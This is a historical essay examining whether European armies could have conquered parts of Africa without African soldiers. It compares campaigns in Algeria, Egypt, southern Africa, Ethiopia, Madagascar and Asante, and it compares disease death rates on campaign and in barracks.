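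That comparison is unfair in one respect, because Algeria was a settler colony. In his report, Tocqueville listed fertile land that the French had taken from Algerians, including some who had fought for France, and compensation that the French had promised but never paid. He thought the size of the army depended above all on how France treated the people it ruled. A colony that collected taxes and left farmers their fields would have needed fewer soldiers, wherever they came from. But the danger in Algeria was real, and after France withdrew much of the garrison to fight Prussia in 1870, a large part of the country revolted in 1871.

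#### The Algerians on the French side

Few of the regular soldiers were Algerian, partly because few Algerians wanted to join. Frémeaux (2009), in *Les premières troupes supplétives en Algérie*, counts about 10,000 Algerians in an army of 90,000 in 1864. Men used to fighting beside their relatives, for honour or plunder, disliked barracks and thought a soldier under a heavy pack looked like a servant. The Zouaves took their name from the Zwawa, a Kabyle confederation from which the French had hoped to recruit, but the corps soon consisted entirely of Frenchmen. Bugeaud wanted Algerian units only as a supplement. He thought they would stay loyal as long as a strong French army made France look like the winning side.

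The irregular horsemen were important despite their small numbers. Around 1850 there were 3,000 to 5,000 permanent ones, beside 70,000 regulars. They were somewhere between African soldiers and allies. Each man agreed to serve under a particular French officer and could leave when he liked, except in battle, and most drew their pay from local taxes rather than the army's budget. Others came from the *makhzen* tribes, which had fought for the Ottoman governors in return for land and tax exemptions and made the same arrangement with the French. The Douair and Zmela near Oran, who allied with France in 1835, could field 500 to 800 riders. On campaign the horsemen scouted ahead and hunted down enemy scouts. They made the first rush on a camp and chased whoever fled, while the French infantry stayed in formation.

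Frémeaux thinks that troops from France could not have done the job alone. They suffered badly from heat, thirst and fever, and so did their horses. Hardly any of the men spoke Arabic, and governments limited both money and troop numbers. The shortage of men is the weaker part of his argument. France increased its force from 18,000 men to 101,000 in fifteen years, so it could have found 5,000 more, though not 5,000 riders who knew where a tribe took its herds in a dry spring. But French officers did learn the language and the country, and they could still have hired guides. Without the horsemen, France would probably have fought a longer war, with more raids that found an empty valley, but defeat seems unlikely.

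The *goums*, warriors whom chiefs called out for a single campaign, were easier to do without militarily. They plundered for themselves, often fled at the first resistance and sometimes made private deals with the tribe they had been sent to raid. Some French officers thought the only real reason to call them out was to keep them from joining the rebels. If those officers were right, replacing the *goums* with French cavalry would have added men to the rebel side and made the army more expensive.

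#### What the Chamber was willing to pay

Disease killed far more soldiers than combat did. Thoral reports that between 1831 and 1851 the army lost 92,329 men in hospital and 3,336 in combat. In *Malaria and French Imperialism* (1983), the historian William Cohen cites a death rate of 77 per 1,000 a year for 1837–47. That was about a ninth of the rate for British soldiers on the Gold Coast in the 1820s, but it would still kill 7,700 men a year in an army of 100,000. The barracks death rate in Algeria had fallen to 11 per 1,000 by 1892, long after the main fighting ended.

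The losses of 1840 were the worst since the invasion, and Pierre-Jean Linon, who has written on the army's medical service, describes how they led deputies to speak up when the Chamber debated the Algerian budget in April 1841. The Chamber nevertheless kept voting the money, and the army grew for five more years. This fits poorly with Robinson's view that governments would pay for empire only if they could get it cheaply.

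The Algerian case is less awkward than it looks, for two reasons. First, Algeria lay a few days' sail from Toulon, and many deputies wanted to settle French farmers there, which nobody proposed for the upper Niger. Second, the commitment grew gradually. No minister asked the Chamber in 1830 to commit 100,000 soldiers and accept nearly 96,000 deaths, and it would have refused if one had. Tocqueville wrote that each conquest seemed to make the next one necessary, and that not knowing how heavy the burden would become wore the country out more than its weight did.

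Even then, the French stopped at the edge of the farmland. Tocqueville's commission advised against occupying the steppe to the south, which France ruled loosely through local chiefs. When France did take the Sahara, around 1900, the same army had seventy years of experience in Algeria, yet it chose to rely largely on camel riders from the Chaamba, a people of the Algerian south. In 1902 a force of Chaamba irregulars under a single French lieutenant decisively defeated the Tuareg of the Hoggar mountains at Tit.

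### Egypt

Britain's invasion of Egypt in 1882 took about two months. Ahmed Urabi, an Egyptian colonel, had led a movement against foreign control and against the khedive, the country's ruler. The Royal Navy bombarded Alexandria on 11 July. France considered taking part, but its Chamber of Deputies refused the money at the end of July, and Britain went ahead alone.

General Garnet Wolseley had about 24,000 men from Britain and its Mediterranean garrisons and about 7,000 from India. Hardly any Africans fought on his side. He seized the Suez Canal, landed at Ismailia and moved inland along the railway. After a night march, his troops stormed Urabi's trenches at Tel el-Kebir before dawn on 13 September and took them in about an hour. The battle killed 57 of Wolseley's men and perhaps 2,000 Egyptians. British cavalry reached Cairo the next day, and the city surrendered.

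The war against Urabi is the clearest evidence from this period that European troops could win without African help. But Urabi's army was organised on European lines and fought as a European army would have, dug in with modern rifles and artillery and waiting for an attack, so defeating it required no search of the countryside. Algiers had fallen just as quickly in 1830, for much the same reason.

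Egypt also had a government that the British could keep in place. The khedive had sided with them, and his officials, tax collectors and police went on working under British supervision. As a result, a garrison that soon fell below 10,000 men was enough for a country of nearly seven million. That is fewer than two soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with about thirty in Algeria, and the difference was not due to where the troops were born.

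The garrison had a high death rate from typhoid, according to *Disease and Empire by Philip D. Curtin (Book Review)*, a post by the blogger bioeconometrician. Typhoid spreads through dirty water and has little to do with the tropics. The French had the same trouble in Tunisia, where they lost 61 men per 1,000 in 1881 despite fairly light resistance to their invasion, according to figures Cohen cites. In Egypt, Britain turned to local recruits almost at once. It disbanded Urabi's army and in 1883 began raising a new Egyptian army under British officers, which later supplied most of the troops at Omdurman.

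### The Zulu, the Pedi and the Ndebele

Southern Africa had no state like the khedive's to take over, and its wars mixed Europeans, irregulars and allied armies in very different proportions. The figures below are approximate, and counts differ.

| Campaign | Europeans | Africans fighting beside them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transvaal against the Pedi, 1876 | 2,000 | 3,000, mostly Swazi | Failure |
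| Britain against the Zulu, January 1879 | 8,000 | 7,000 irregulars | Defeat at Isandlwana |
| Britain against the Zulu at Ulundi, July 1879 | 4,200 | 1,000 | Victory |
| Britain against the Pedi, November 1879 | 1,800 | 10,000, mostly Swazi | Victory |
| Chartered company against the Ndebele, 1893 | 1,200 | 1,000 | Victory |
| Company and Britain against the Ndebele, 1896 | 2,000 | Several hundred | Negotiated peace |

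The share of Africans in a force does not predict the result. On 22 January 1879, the British lost at Isandlwana with a mixed force of Europeans and Africans spread too thinly around an unfortified camp. About 20,000 Zulu overran it and killed more than 1,300 of the roughly 1,700 defenders, including about 470 Africans. Britain then sent around 10,000 more men. For the rest of the war the Zulu mostly attacked troops who were ready for them, behind wagons and earthworks at Khambula in March and in a hollow square at Ulundi, the royal capital, on 4 July. Breech-loading rifles and artillery stopped them each time. At Ulundi four-fifths of the British force was European, and about a dozen of its men were killed.

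British regulars could win this war, and the irregulars of the Natal Native Contingent, most of whom carried spears, did not decide it. Other Africans were harder to do without. Mounted men from Natal did much of the scouting, and African drivers and leaders handled most of the ox teams that pulled the army's wagons. The campaign was also healthy by colonial standards. Just over 1,000 British soldiers were killed in action and about 350 died of disease, whereas in Algeria disease killed more soldiers than combat did.

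An ambitious official could start an unauthorised war without African soldiers. French officers on the upper Niger used them, but Sir Bartle Frere, the British high commissioner in South Africa, forced war on the Zulu king against the wishes of the British government, relying mainly on British regulars. Such a war required troops on the spot, who were usually but not necessarily African.

Britain did not try to hold Zululand after defeating it in 1879. Wolseley, who took over after Ulundi, captured and exiled King Cetshwayo, divided the kingdom among thirteen chiefs and withdrew the army. The chiefs were soon at war with one another. The historian Jeff Guy has argued that this civil war, more than the British invasion, destroyed the Zulu kingdom. Britain did not annex the country until 1887, so the 1879 campaign is good evidence about winning battles but provides almost none about occupying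 territory.

#### Two attacks on the Pedi

The Pedi of the eastern Transvaal, under their king Sekhukhune, had bought several thousand guns with wages from the diamond fields, and they fought from fortified hills. In 1876 the Transvaal, then an independent Boer republic, attacked them with a commando of its own citizens and a Swazi army. The Swazi stormed one stronghold but went home, disgusted that the Boers had hung back. The Boers reached Sekhukhune's capital, but lost heart and withdrew. The failure helped bankrupt the republic, and Britain annexed it the next year.

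A small British expedition turned back in 1878 for lack of water and grazing. In November 1879 Wolseley tried again with about 1,400 British infantry, 400 colonial horsemen and 10,000 Africans, about 8,000 of them Swazi. The Swazi came over the mountain behind Sekhukhune's capital while the British attacked from the front. Sekhukhune surrendered a few days later. The Swazi lost about 500 men, and the Europeans about a dozen.

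The Swazi fought in both campaigns, but two things had changed by 1879. There were more than three times as many Swazi as in 1876, and they fought beside regular infantry with artillery who did not go home. Either change might have been enough, so comparing the campaigns does not show whether the Swazi made the difference. The casualties are better evidence. Without the Swazi, British infantry would have had to climb the mountain, with losses closer to 500 than to 12. Britain had several times that many men in Zululand a few months earlier and could have used them, though Wolseley was under pressure to save money.

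Very few of the Africans on the British side were soldiers in British pay. The Swazi fought for their own king against an old enemy, and took cattle. Britain could have had their help without enlisting any Africans.

#### Settlers as soldiers

Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company recruited European soldiers more cheaply for its 1893 invasion of Matabeleland by promising each volunteer a farm of 6,000 acres, gold claims and a share of the captured cattle. The main column, about 700 white men with a few hundred Africans, won two battles in a week, fighting from behind its wagons with Maxim guns. Kgama's Ngwato joined a separate column from the south, which drew off part of the Ndebele army, but Kgama took his men home before the war ended, with smallpox in the camp and the ploughing season approaching. King Lobengula burned his capital, fled, and died a few months later.

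The company conquered a fairly large kingdom in about three months with mostly European troops, and for far less than a regular campaign would have cost. This was possible only where Europeans wanted to live, because an offer of 6,000 acres in the Niger Delta would have persuaded nobody to fight there.

The company held Matabeleland with a small white police force and several hundred African policemen, many of them Ndebele. At the end of 1895 it sent most of the white police on a failed raid into the Transvaal. The Ndebele rose in March 1896, and roughly half the African police joined them, taking their rifles. Settlers held Bulawayo behind barricades until relief came from the south. The relief forces consisted of white volunteers, British troops and a few hundred Africans. They pushed the Ndebele into the Matopo Hills but could not get them out. General Carrington, who commanded the relief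 forces, wanted a much larger force for the next dry season. Rhodes, whose company would have had to pay for it, went into the hills and negotiated instead.

The 1896 campaign in neighbouring Mashonaland had the lowest disease death rate of any major British overseas deployment up to then, according to bioeconometrician's summary of Philip Curtin's figures, so disease was not the obstacle. Even so, the two risings killed about a tenth of the white population. Bugeaud's experience showed how many men Carrington would have needed to starve out an enemy in the hills, but no company could afford that many.

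### The South African War

From 1899 to 1902 Britain fought the two Boer republics, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, and both sides claimed to be fighting a white man's war. The war was the closest any government came to deciding, for its own reasons, not to enlist Africans. Britain also kept Indian regiments out of the fighting, although they were available and experienced.

According to the historian Edward Paice, the Second Boer War lasted two and a half years, involved more than 400,000 British and colonial troops and cost over £200 million, about ten times the value of the gold the Transvaal's mines had produced in 1899. According to a review by bioeconometrician, the Boers never had more than 50,000 men in the field. The same review puts the British total at over half a million, which is higher than most counts. About 22,000 British soldiers died, roughly two-thirds of them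 from disease, above all typhoid.

As in Algeria, taking the capitals was quicker than ending the war. British troops were in Pretoria by June 1900, but the war lasted two more years because mounted Boers refused to fight set battles. Lord Kitchener responded much as Bugeaud had. His columns burned farms and drove off livestock, while lines of blockhouses and barbed wire divided the country. The army put civilians in camps, where about 28,000 Boers and at least 20,000 Africans died. The Boers had modern rifles, good horses and long experience of shooting from cover, so Britain would have needed fewer troops against almost any African army.

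Africans took part in the "white man's war" from the start, driving wagons, digging trenches, carrying messages and scouting. In the guerrilla phase the British armed many of them to guard blockhouses and ride with the columns. Kitchener admitted to arming about 10,000, while David Lloyd George, then an opposition politician, put the number at 30,000. Even the larger figure was small compared with the British army, which could have supplied the guards itself. The scouts would have been harder to replace, for the same reasons as in Algeria.

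Britain could afford a European army on this scale and agreed to pay for this one. But the Treasury had first asked Parliament for only £10 million, and Parliament, like the French Chamber, approved the rest in stages, when Britain's prestige was already at stake. The country being fought over also had the world's largest goldfield and a substantial British population. Britain avoided the cost of a large permanent garrison by offering the Boers generous peace terms. It promised them self-government, granted it within five years, and left Africans in the former republics without the vote. Germany also discovered how expensive a European army was when it fought in South West Africa after 1904.

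### Ethiopia, 1935–36

Italy's second attempt to conquer Ethiopia came a generation after the rest of the conquest and nearly forty years after Adwa. It was the largest colonial invasion in African history. Italian forces crossed the frontier on 3 October 1935 and entered Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936. By then Mussolini had sent more than 300,000 Italian soldiers and around 100,000 Italian labourers, many of whom built roads for the army. Italian aircraft bombed the Ethiopian armies and sprayed them with mustard gas.

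Parsons, in *The Military Experiences of Ordinary Africans in World War II*, puts the number of Somalis, Eritreans and Libyans in the invasion force at about 40,000. Other counts, which run to the end of the campaign, are about twice as high. Africans therefore made up between an eighth and a fifth of the troops, though Italian generals often sent the Eritreans in first, partly to keep Italian deaths down. That share is hard to reconcile with Parsons's claim that inexpensive colonial forces gave Mussolini the means to pursue his imperial ambitions.

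Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 shows that a fairly poor European state could conquer the strongest independent country in Africa mainly with its own men, if its government was determined enough. It is much weaker evidence about the 1890s, because Italy had lorries, aircraft and far better medicine, much of the fighting took place in cool highlands, and Mussolini faced no parliament that could refuse him.

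Parsons's description fits the occupation much better. Ethiopian resistance never stopped, and in parts of the country the Italians controlled little beyond the towns and main roads for years. By 1941 the Italian army in East Africa had grown to more than 250,000 men, about 71 per cent of them African. Some of that growth was mobilisation for the Second World War, but Italy was also trying to use Africans to hold a country it had conquered with Italians. Most of the African soldiers were unwilling conscripts, and many units mutinied or deserted when Britain's African and Indian troops attacked that year.

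## European troops in tropical Africa: Asante and Madagascar

Malaria was far more dangerous in lowland tropical Africa than in Algeria or on the South African plateau. People who had survived repeated attacks in childhood had some protection, but European soldiers had none and usually fell ill within weeks. European governments therefore seldom sent large numbers of their own soldiers into such areas. Britain sent them against Asante, a kingdom inland from the Gold Coast, in 1874, and France sent them to Madagascar in 1895.

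The British in Asante and the French in Madagascar both took the enemy's capital, but about 3 per cent of the Europeans died on the British campaign and about 40 per cent on the French one. If the French simply managed their campaign badly, European armies might have been a workable substitute for African ones even in the tropics. The case that African soldiers were necessary is much stronger if the British succeeded only because their war was short.

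### Madagascar, 1895

The Merina kingdom ruled most of Madagascar from Antananarivo, in the central highlands. France fought the kingdom between 1883 and 1885 and won a treaty. In 1894 Queen Ranavalona III refused a French protectorate, and the French government decided to invade.

The French had plenty of warning about the fever. Jennings (2017) points out in *Perspectives on French Colonial Madagascar* that France had occupied small islands off the coast since 1821, and that Europeans had long known Madagascar as "the Frenchman's grave". A British missionary reported that the Merina king Radama I claimed to have two great generals, forest and fever. Promoters of colonisation replied that the interior was healthy. In 1885 Vice-Admiral Thomasset, who led a colonial lobby group, passed on a description of the interior as a tropical Normandy. They had a point about the highlands, but an army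 had to cross the lowlands to reach them.

General Jacques Duchesne landed about 15,000 soldiers and 6,000 carriers and drivers at Majunga, on the north-west coast, most of them in April and May 1895. He planned to send his supplies up the Betsiboka river by boat and then on to the capital, some 300 miles from the coast, in light metal carts. The boats arrived late and could not take the supplies far enough. The carts needed a road, and there wasn't one, so Duchesne had his soldiers build one.

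The soldiers worked on the road until early September, digging cuttings and bridging swamps. Charles Sajous (1898), in *Malaria and the Cuban Campaign*, blamed this work for most of the deaths. Sajous, a doctor who had watched one of the regiments leave Paris, could not understand why the army had not used local labour. Like most doctors of the time, he thought that freshly dug soil gave off poisonous vapours. The real danger was probably mosquitoes, which bit the exhausted men as they camped beside marshes for months. A wire report of 20 August in the Evening Post's *The French Expedition to Madagascar* put the number of soldiers down with fever at 4,000, when the army had come about halfway.

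The Merina army did much less harm. It had tens of thousands of men on paper, but most were untrained and badly fed, and many officers took bribes to let them go home. It attacked a French post at Tsarasaotra on 29 June and lost. On 22 August it abandoned strong positions at Andriba without a fight.

#### The flying column

By early August, Duchesne saw that the army would soon be too sick to fight. He decided to leave the carts behind and send his fittest men ahead with pack mules. The column left Andriba on 14 September with 4,013 soldiers, 237 officers, 1,515 drivers and 2,809 mules, according to what appears to be an extract from a history of the Foreign Legion on the website Weapons and Warfare. Two battalions of Algerian tirailleurs and one of the Foreign Legion led the way. French marines followed with Malagasy and West African soldiers. What was left of the main French conscript regiment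 guarded the baggage with more marines and Africans.

Even these men were in a terrible state. One Legion lieutenant wrote that officers had to beat feverish soldiers with clubs to keep them moving, because anyone who stayed behind would die. On 19 September they reached the Ambohimena mountains, the last strong defensive position before the capital. The Algerians and legionnaires advanced from the front while marines and Malagasy soldiers climbed round the flank. The Malagasy were Sakalava from the west of the island, old enemies of the Merina. When they appeared on the ridge, the defenders panicked and ran. The Merina army shrank from 7,000 men on 12 September to 1,313 by 23 September, most of them starving.

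On 30 September the French shelled the royal palace from the surrounding heights, and the queen surrendered. The column had covered the second half of the route in sixteen days, after the army had spent more than four months on the first half. Only about 25 French soldiers had died in combat.

#### Who died

France sent an unusually large number of its own men. The table below breaks down the infantry, the easiest part of the force to itemize. The strengths of the 200th Infantry, the Legion and the colonial regiment are based on the usual 800 men per battalion. Sajous gives the deaths in the 200th, and Weapons and Warfare gives most of the other losses. "Lost" includes men who were sick or evacuated as well as the dead.

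| Unit | Where the men came from | Strength | Recorded losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200th Infantry | Conscripts from France | 2,400 | More than 900 dead |
| 13th Marine Infantry | France | 2,400 | Down to 1,500 men |
| Chasseurs à pied (light infantry) | France, partly Alpine troops | 800 | Only 350 fit to hold a rifle |
| Foreign Legion battalion | Mostly Europe | 800 | Needed 150 replacements by September |
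| Algerian tirailleurs | Algeria | 1,600 | 450 lost |
| Colonial regiment | Hausa, Malagasy and volunteers from Réunion | 2,400 | 600 lost, mostly men from Réunion |

Just under a third of the infantry was African. The rest of the force was mainly French gunners, engineers, cavalry and support troops, and some of them suffered as badly as the infantry. One company of engineers went to build a bridge and came back with three officers and ten men. Only 20 of 150 cavalrymen could still mount a horse.

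The best-known total is about 6,000 deaths, four-fifths of them French. That means roughly 4,800 of 12,000 Europeans died (40 per cent), compared with 1,200 of 9,000 African soldiers, carriers and drivers (13 per cent). Both percentages are rough because the number of Europeans is an estimate and the volunteers from Réunion are hard to classify.

Other sources give different totals. Surgeon-Major-General Jameson, head of the British army's medical department, gave 4,189 deaths from disease and seven in action in a speech reported in *The Best in the World* (1898). He probably counted only soldiers. Migliani (2023), in *Laveran, le médecin militaire*, puts the deaths at 8,000 to 8,500, a quarter of the force, and attributes 72 per cent of them to malaria. That would mean an expedition of more than 30,000 men, far more than other counts allow, so the lower totals seem safer.

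Being African did not by itself keep men safe. The army had recruited many of its mule drivers among the Kabyles of northern Algeria, who started before dawn, often arrived after midnight and got little food. When they fell ill, the hospitals turned them away, claiming to be full. According to bioeconometrician's summary of Philip Curtin's research, soldiers of African descent from the Caribbean died in West Africa much as Europeans did. The Algerian tirailleurs probably had advantages over the conscripts of the 200th, since they were older, long-service soldiers who were used to marching in the heat, and some had grown up in malarial districts.

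They weren't spared the hard work either. Les Tirailleurs' *Synthèse, 3e partie*, a chronicle of France's North African regiments, places them in the brigade that was still building the road in August. They had also been in front for much of the campaign. An Algerian battalion landed in February as the advance guard, and Algerians fought in most of the main engagements, from the first forts near the coast to the attack on the capital. French staff officers praised them and regretted not bringing more.

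#### Could the French have done it alone?

France could probably have taken Antananarivo without African soldiers. The flying column would have been perhaps half the size, but the defenders were deserting by the thousand, and 2,000 legionnaires and marines might have been enough. France could also have sent more Europeans, though more of them would have died. But a column of 2,000 half-starved men with no reserve would have been in great danger if the Merina army had seriously defended the mountains, and a French officer choosing his troops in 1894 could not have known that it would run.

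France sent most of its metropolitan troops home at the end of December 1895. A revolt was already spreading across the highlands, and by the summer of 1896 the rebels, known as the *menalamba* or "red shawls", had blockaded the capital. General Joseph Gallieni took command in September and broke the revolt with a force that had a much smaller share of Europeans. It included Algerian, West African and Malagasy soldiers as well as legionnaires and marines. *Les Tirailleurs* describes how Algerian companies held posts and patrolled the country until early 1898. Perhaps 100,000 Malagasy died, many of them from hunger and disease.

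French deaths in the revolt were only in the hundreds. African soldiers were part of the reason for the improvement, but the highland climate was also healthier and soldiers lived in fixed posts instead of roadside camps. Still, using African soldiers allowed France to hold the island without sending another 12,000 men from Europe.

### Two wars against Asante

Twenty-one years before Duchesne landed, Sir Garnet Wolseley had taken a European force through tropical forest with far fewer deaths. Asante invaded the coastal districts under British protection in 1873, and Wolseley arrived that October with orders to drive its army out. At first he had only African levies and small units of Hausa and Caribbean soldiers. The levies performed badly, and in one engagement most of them ran. This helped Wolseley persuade the government to send the British battalions he had wanted from the start.

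Wolseley kept most of the Europeans aboard ship until the road from the coast to the Prah river was ready. African labourers, directed by British engineers, had built about 70 miles of road, with 237 bridges and a camp roughly every ten miles. The camps had huts, hospitals and clean water. About 2,500 Europeans landed on 1 January 1874, with orders to take quinine every day and to boil and filter all their drinking water.

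Wolseley's force met the main Asante army at Amoafo on 31 January, with about 1,500 Europeans and 700 Africans in the fighting column. The Asante fired muskets at close range from thick undergrowth and wounded nearly 200 of his men but killed only a handful. British breech-loaders did far more damage. Wolseley entered Kumasi, the capital, on 4 February. The king had left, and nobody came to make peace. Food was short and heavy rain had begun, so Wolseley burned the city two days later and marched back to the coast. Most of the Europeans had sailed before the end of February.

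Eighteen Europeans had died in battle or of wounds and 55 of disease, or about 22 per 1,000 from disease in less than two months. Most of the men had been ill at some point, so the force would have become much weaker if it had stayed.

Wolseley's regulars won the battles, and African soldiers had only a supporting role in them. The carriers mattered far more than these soldiers. Thousands of carriers deserted in January, and Wolseley sent most of one British battalion back to its ship because he couldn't supply it on the march. John Glover, a former British governor of Lagos, marched to Kumasi from the east with about 700 Hausa and Yoruba troops, but arrived after the city had burned. His approach may have helped persuade the king to accept peace terms.

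#### The war of 1900

Britain sent another expedition to Kumasi in the winter of 1895–96. It met no resistance, exiled the king, Prempeh, and left a garrison in a new fort. In March 1900 the British governor, Sir Frederick Hodgson, went to Kumasi and demanded the Golden Stool, the sacred symbol of the Asante nation. Many Asante rose under Yaa Asantewaa, a queen mother, and besieged him in the fort.

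Britain had sent most of its available army to South Africa, so Colonel James Willcocks had to fight with soldiers from other parts of the empire. They came from northern Nigeria, Lagos, the Gold Coast and Sierra Leone. Others came from Nyasaland, on the other side of the continent, with a small group of Sikhs from the Indian Army. Willcocks eventually had more than 3,000 men. Almost all the Europeans were officers, sergeants or medical staff, and no British battalion took part.

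Hodgson broke out of the fort in June with most of its starving garrison, and Willcocks relieved the rest on 15 July. The war went on until the autumn. The Asante had attacked in the open at Amoafo, but now they built long log stockades beside the forest paths and fired from behind them. The African infantry learned to rush these with bayonets after a bombardment. Willcocks lost about a thousand men killed, wounded, missing or dead of disease. Britain formally annexed Asante the next year, and African soldiers continued to garrison it.

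The two wars are an imperfect comparison. In 1874 Asante had a king and a full field army. In 1900 the king was in exile, and several Asante chiefs stayed loyal to Britain or did nothing. Willcocks also had better rifles, Maxims and field guns. In some ways, though, his troops had the harder military task, because they had to take one stockade after another and then keep control of the country.

The best evidence that African soldiers were needed is the timing of the campaigns. Wolseley could choose his season, and he had his regulars march in the driest weeks of the year and leave before the rains. But the Asante began their siege just as the rains were starting. A European relief force would have had to march through the worst of the fever season or wait until December, by which time the garrison would have been dead. Willcocks's African soldiers marched through waist-deep water in June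 and July. European troops might have got through, but they would probably have fared more like Duchesne's men than Wolseley's.

Britain kept a small garrison in Kumasi because by 1900 it aimed to rule Asante. It could have avoided this problem by burning the city whenever Asante caused trouble and then leaving, but such punitive raids would not have given it control of the country.

### Campaign and barracks death rates

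The view that medicine opened Africa to Europeans depends largely on quinine, which is central to Headrick's explanation of the conquest. Doctors had evidence that the drug worked. *Monthly Summary*, a nineteenth-century medical digest, reported a Dr Jones's argument for giving it to healthy men as a preventive. Jones cited a naval squadron off West Africa in 1856 whose 1,680 men took it daily, and only seven of them died of fever.

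That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the men were at sea. In 1847 a British naval doctor, Alexander Bryson, published figures showing that sailors who stayed aboard ship were at hardly any risk of malaria. Quinine may have helped Jones's squadron, but the men would have had a low death rate even without it.

Curtin separated troops on campaign from troops in barracks. A single average for "soldiers in Africa" mixes two groups that lived very differently. In barracks, an army could choose a healthy site, pipe in clean water, drain the ground and make sure men took their quinine. On campaign, men drank from streams, slept on wet ground and marched while ill, and their medicine was often behind them with the baggage. Jameson said that the French general in Madagascar had left medical and sanitary equipment at the base despite his doctors' protests.

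Figures that William Cohen collected from French colonies show the same difference. The table gives deaths per 1,000 French troops, combining Cohen's figures in *Malaria and French Imperialism* with Curtin's for Madagascar, as quoted by bioeconometrician.

| Colony | During the conquest | In garrison afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 77 (1837–47) | 11 (1892) |
| Cochinchina (southern Vietnam) | 115 (1861) | 29 (1892) |
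| Tunisia | 61 (1881) | 12 (1892) |
| Madagascar | 300 (1895) | 30 (1897), 5 (1913) |

The figure of 300 for Madagascar is the share of the force that died on the expedition, which lasted less than a year, so the annual rate would be higher. Garrisons had become much safer by the 1890s, but campaigns had not, at least for the French. Madagascar was the latest of the four conquests and by far the deadliest.

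Disease death rates in British campaigns also varied, with no steady improvement. According to Curtin's figures, the 1868 expedition to Magdala in the Ethiopian highlands had a lower rate than Wolseley's march on Kumasi. Wolseley's later expedition up the Nile in 1884–85, which failed to save General Gordon at Khartoum, had about twice the Kumasi rate. The place, the length of the campaign and the general's attention to hygiene mattered more than the date.

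#### Cohen's explanation

Cohen went further than Curtin and argued that medicine had little to do with the fall in French deaths. French troops used little quinine even in the early twentieth century. Large doses caused vomiting, headaches and ringing in the ears, so many men disliked taking it, and doctors disagreed about how and when to give it. In 1880 Alphonse Laveran, a French army doctor, discovered the parasite that causes malaria, but some colleagues still rejected his discovery in the 1890s. In 1902 the Paris school for colonial officials still taught that malaria came from vapours in the soil.

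Cohen thought French deaths fell because African recruits took over more and more of the fighting. Once the fighting was over, better roads and housing made life healthier for the Europeans who remained. He therefore concluded that the empire's expansion lowered the death rate, rather than that a lower death rate made expansion possible.

His argument combines two claims, that African soldiers reduced the number of French deaths and that they reduced the rate. The first is clearly true, because a company with four French officers and sergeants has fewer Frenchmen to lose than a company with a hundred. The second is less obvious, since each remaining Frenchman still had to march through the same country. A figure in Cohen's notes casts doubt on it. French members of an expedition in the western Sudan, apparently in the 1880s, died at a rate of 280 per 1,000, close to the Madagascar rate, even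 though most of the soldiers in France's Sudan campaigns were African.

A French officer could be better off in an African unit, because he had a horse and carriers for his baggage and did not have to dig roads. The rate would also fall in the official statistics as more Frenchmen worked in settled districts and fewer on campaign. But the Sudan figure suggests that campaigning remained very dangerous for the few who still did it. African soldiers mainly allowed France to campaign with a few Frenchmen instead of tens of thousands.

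Cohen listed two of Curtin's works from the 1960s among those he was arguing against. By the time Curtin published *Disease and Empire* in 1998, he had come close to Cohen's position, concluding that the conquest of Africa did much more to improve tropical medicine than medicine did to cause the conquest. Neither historian denied that quinine worked, but both doubted that armies on the march used it well enough to explain why Europeans conquered Africa when they did.

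### What better hygiene could have done

Cohen's evidence comes from France, whose troops died of disease at higher rates than Britain's. Jameson compared eighteen French expeditions in hot climates since 1860 with eighteen British ones and found that the French lost a little over four times as many men to disease, in proportion to their numbers. The ratio is suspect because Jameson was praising his own department at a dinner, and because the expeditions went to different places for different lengths of time.

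He also contrasted the 30 per cent of the French force who died in Madagascar with the 4 per cent who died on Britain's latest Asante expedition, presumably the bloodless one of 1895–96. That expedition lasted about two months, while Duchesne's army spent five to seven months in the field, so the French death rate per month was only two to three times the British one. Good management made a real difference, but a large part of the gap came from the greater length of the French campaign.

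Wolseley's regulars lost about 11 men per 1,000 to disease each month ashore in 1874. At that rate, 12,000 Europeans would have lost about 660 men in five months in Madagascar, instead of 4,800. The rate would probably have risen as the men weakened, and Wolseley had left before the rains. Even if it had tripled, the expedition would have lost fewer than 2,000 men, a bad result but well within the losses France had accepted in Algeria.

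The French could have done this with knowledge they already had. Laveran held the chair of military hygiene at the army's medical school until 1894, and Migliani is surprised that nobody asked him to help plan the expedition. Duchesne could have carried his supplies on mules from the beginning. The flying column suggests that he didn't need the road, although its mules depended on stores that had come to Andriba by road. He could have left conscripts in their early twenties at home and brought more legionnaires and marines.

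Curtin explained that armies so often ignored what their doctors knew because they promoted officers for boldness, ordinary Europeans were careless about hygiene at home as well, and politicians rarely lost office because soldiers had died of fever. But these habits could change. After typhoid killed thousands of British soldiers in South Africa, the public outcry helped the army's medical corps push through reforms. A government that had relied on European troops throughout the 1880s and 1890s would have had much stronger reasons to learn from its losses and might have cut them a good deal by 1900.

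But even with better hygiene, European troops would have replaced African soldiers only by relying more heavily on other Africans. In 1874 African labourers built the camps and the road that kept Wolseley's men healthy, and carriers brought their food and filters. Duchesne used fewer labourers and carriers, so his own soldiers dug the road and carried their packs. In Dahomey in 1892, by contrast, the French commander had 1,858 porters for 1,366 men, and a porter carried each soldier's pack. A European column with good medical care needed more carriers than an African one, and when carriers deserted, as they did in 1874, part of the column had to go home.

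The other difficulty was the length of some wars. European troops could manage a short, well-prepared march in the dry season, and one such march could defeat some African states that relied heavily on a capital or a field army. But France's war against Samori Ture, who moved his whole state eastward across West Africa as the French advanced, lasted on and off from 1882 to 1898. No general could have fought that war with troops who left after two months.

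By the late 1890s, barracks in some places had become safe enough for European garrisons. At Madagascar's 1897 rate, about 300 of every 10,000 French soldiers would have died each year. But a newly conquered district was seldom peaceful enough for soldiers to stay in barracks. They had to patrol it, escort tax collectors and chase rebels through the rainy season, so in the first years a European garrison would often have died at a rate closer to that of a campaign.

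## How African and European units compared in the same campaigns

Even healthy European soldiers might have fought worse than the Africans they replaced, or so much better that one could do the work of three. In the Barue example, Portugal would have needed six or sixteen times as many of its own men, depending on how many African soldiers each European could replace. The best evidence comes from campaigns in which African and European units faced the same enemy. These comparisons are all imperfect, because generals gave the units different rifles, officers and jobs, often based on what they already believed about each unit.

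### Omdurman, 1898

In September 1898 General Herbert Kitchener brought about 8,200 British soldiers and 17,600 Egyptians and Sudanese to the plain outside Omdurman, the capital of the Mahdist state in the Sudan. His despatch, published in the London Gazette, listed eight British infantry battalions and sixteen from the Egyptian army, six of them Sudanese. The Egyptian battalions consisted mainly of peasant conscripts. Lamothe's *Slaves of Fortune* (2011) describes the Sudanese as slave soldiers. Both groups served under a small number of British officers.

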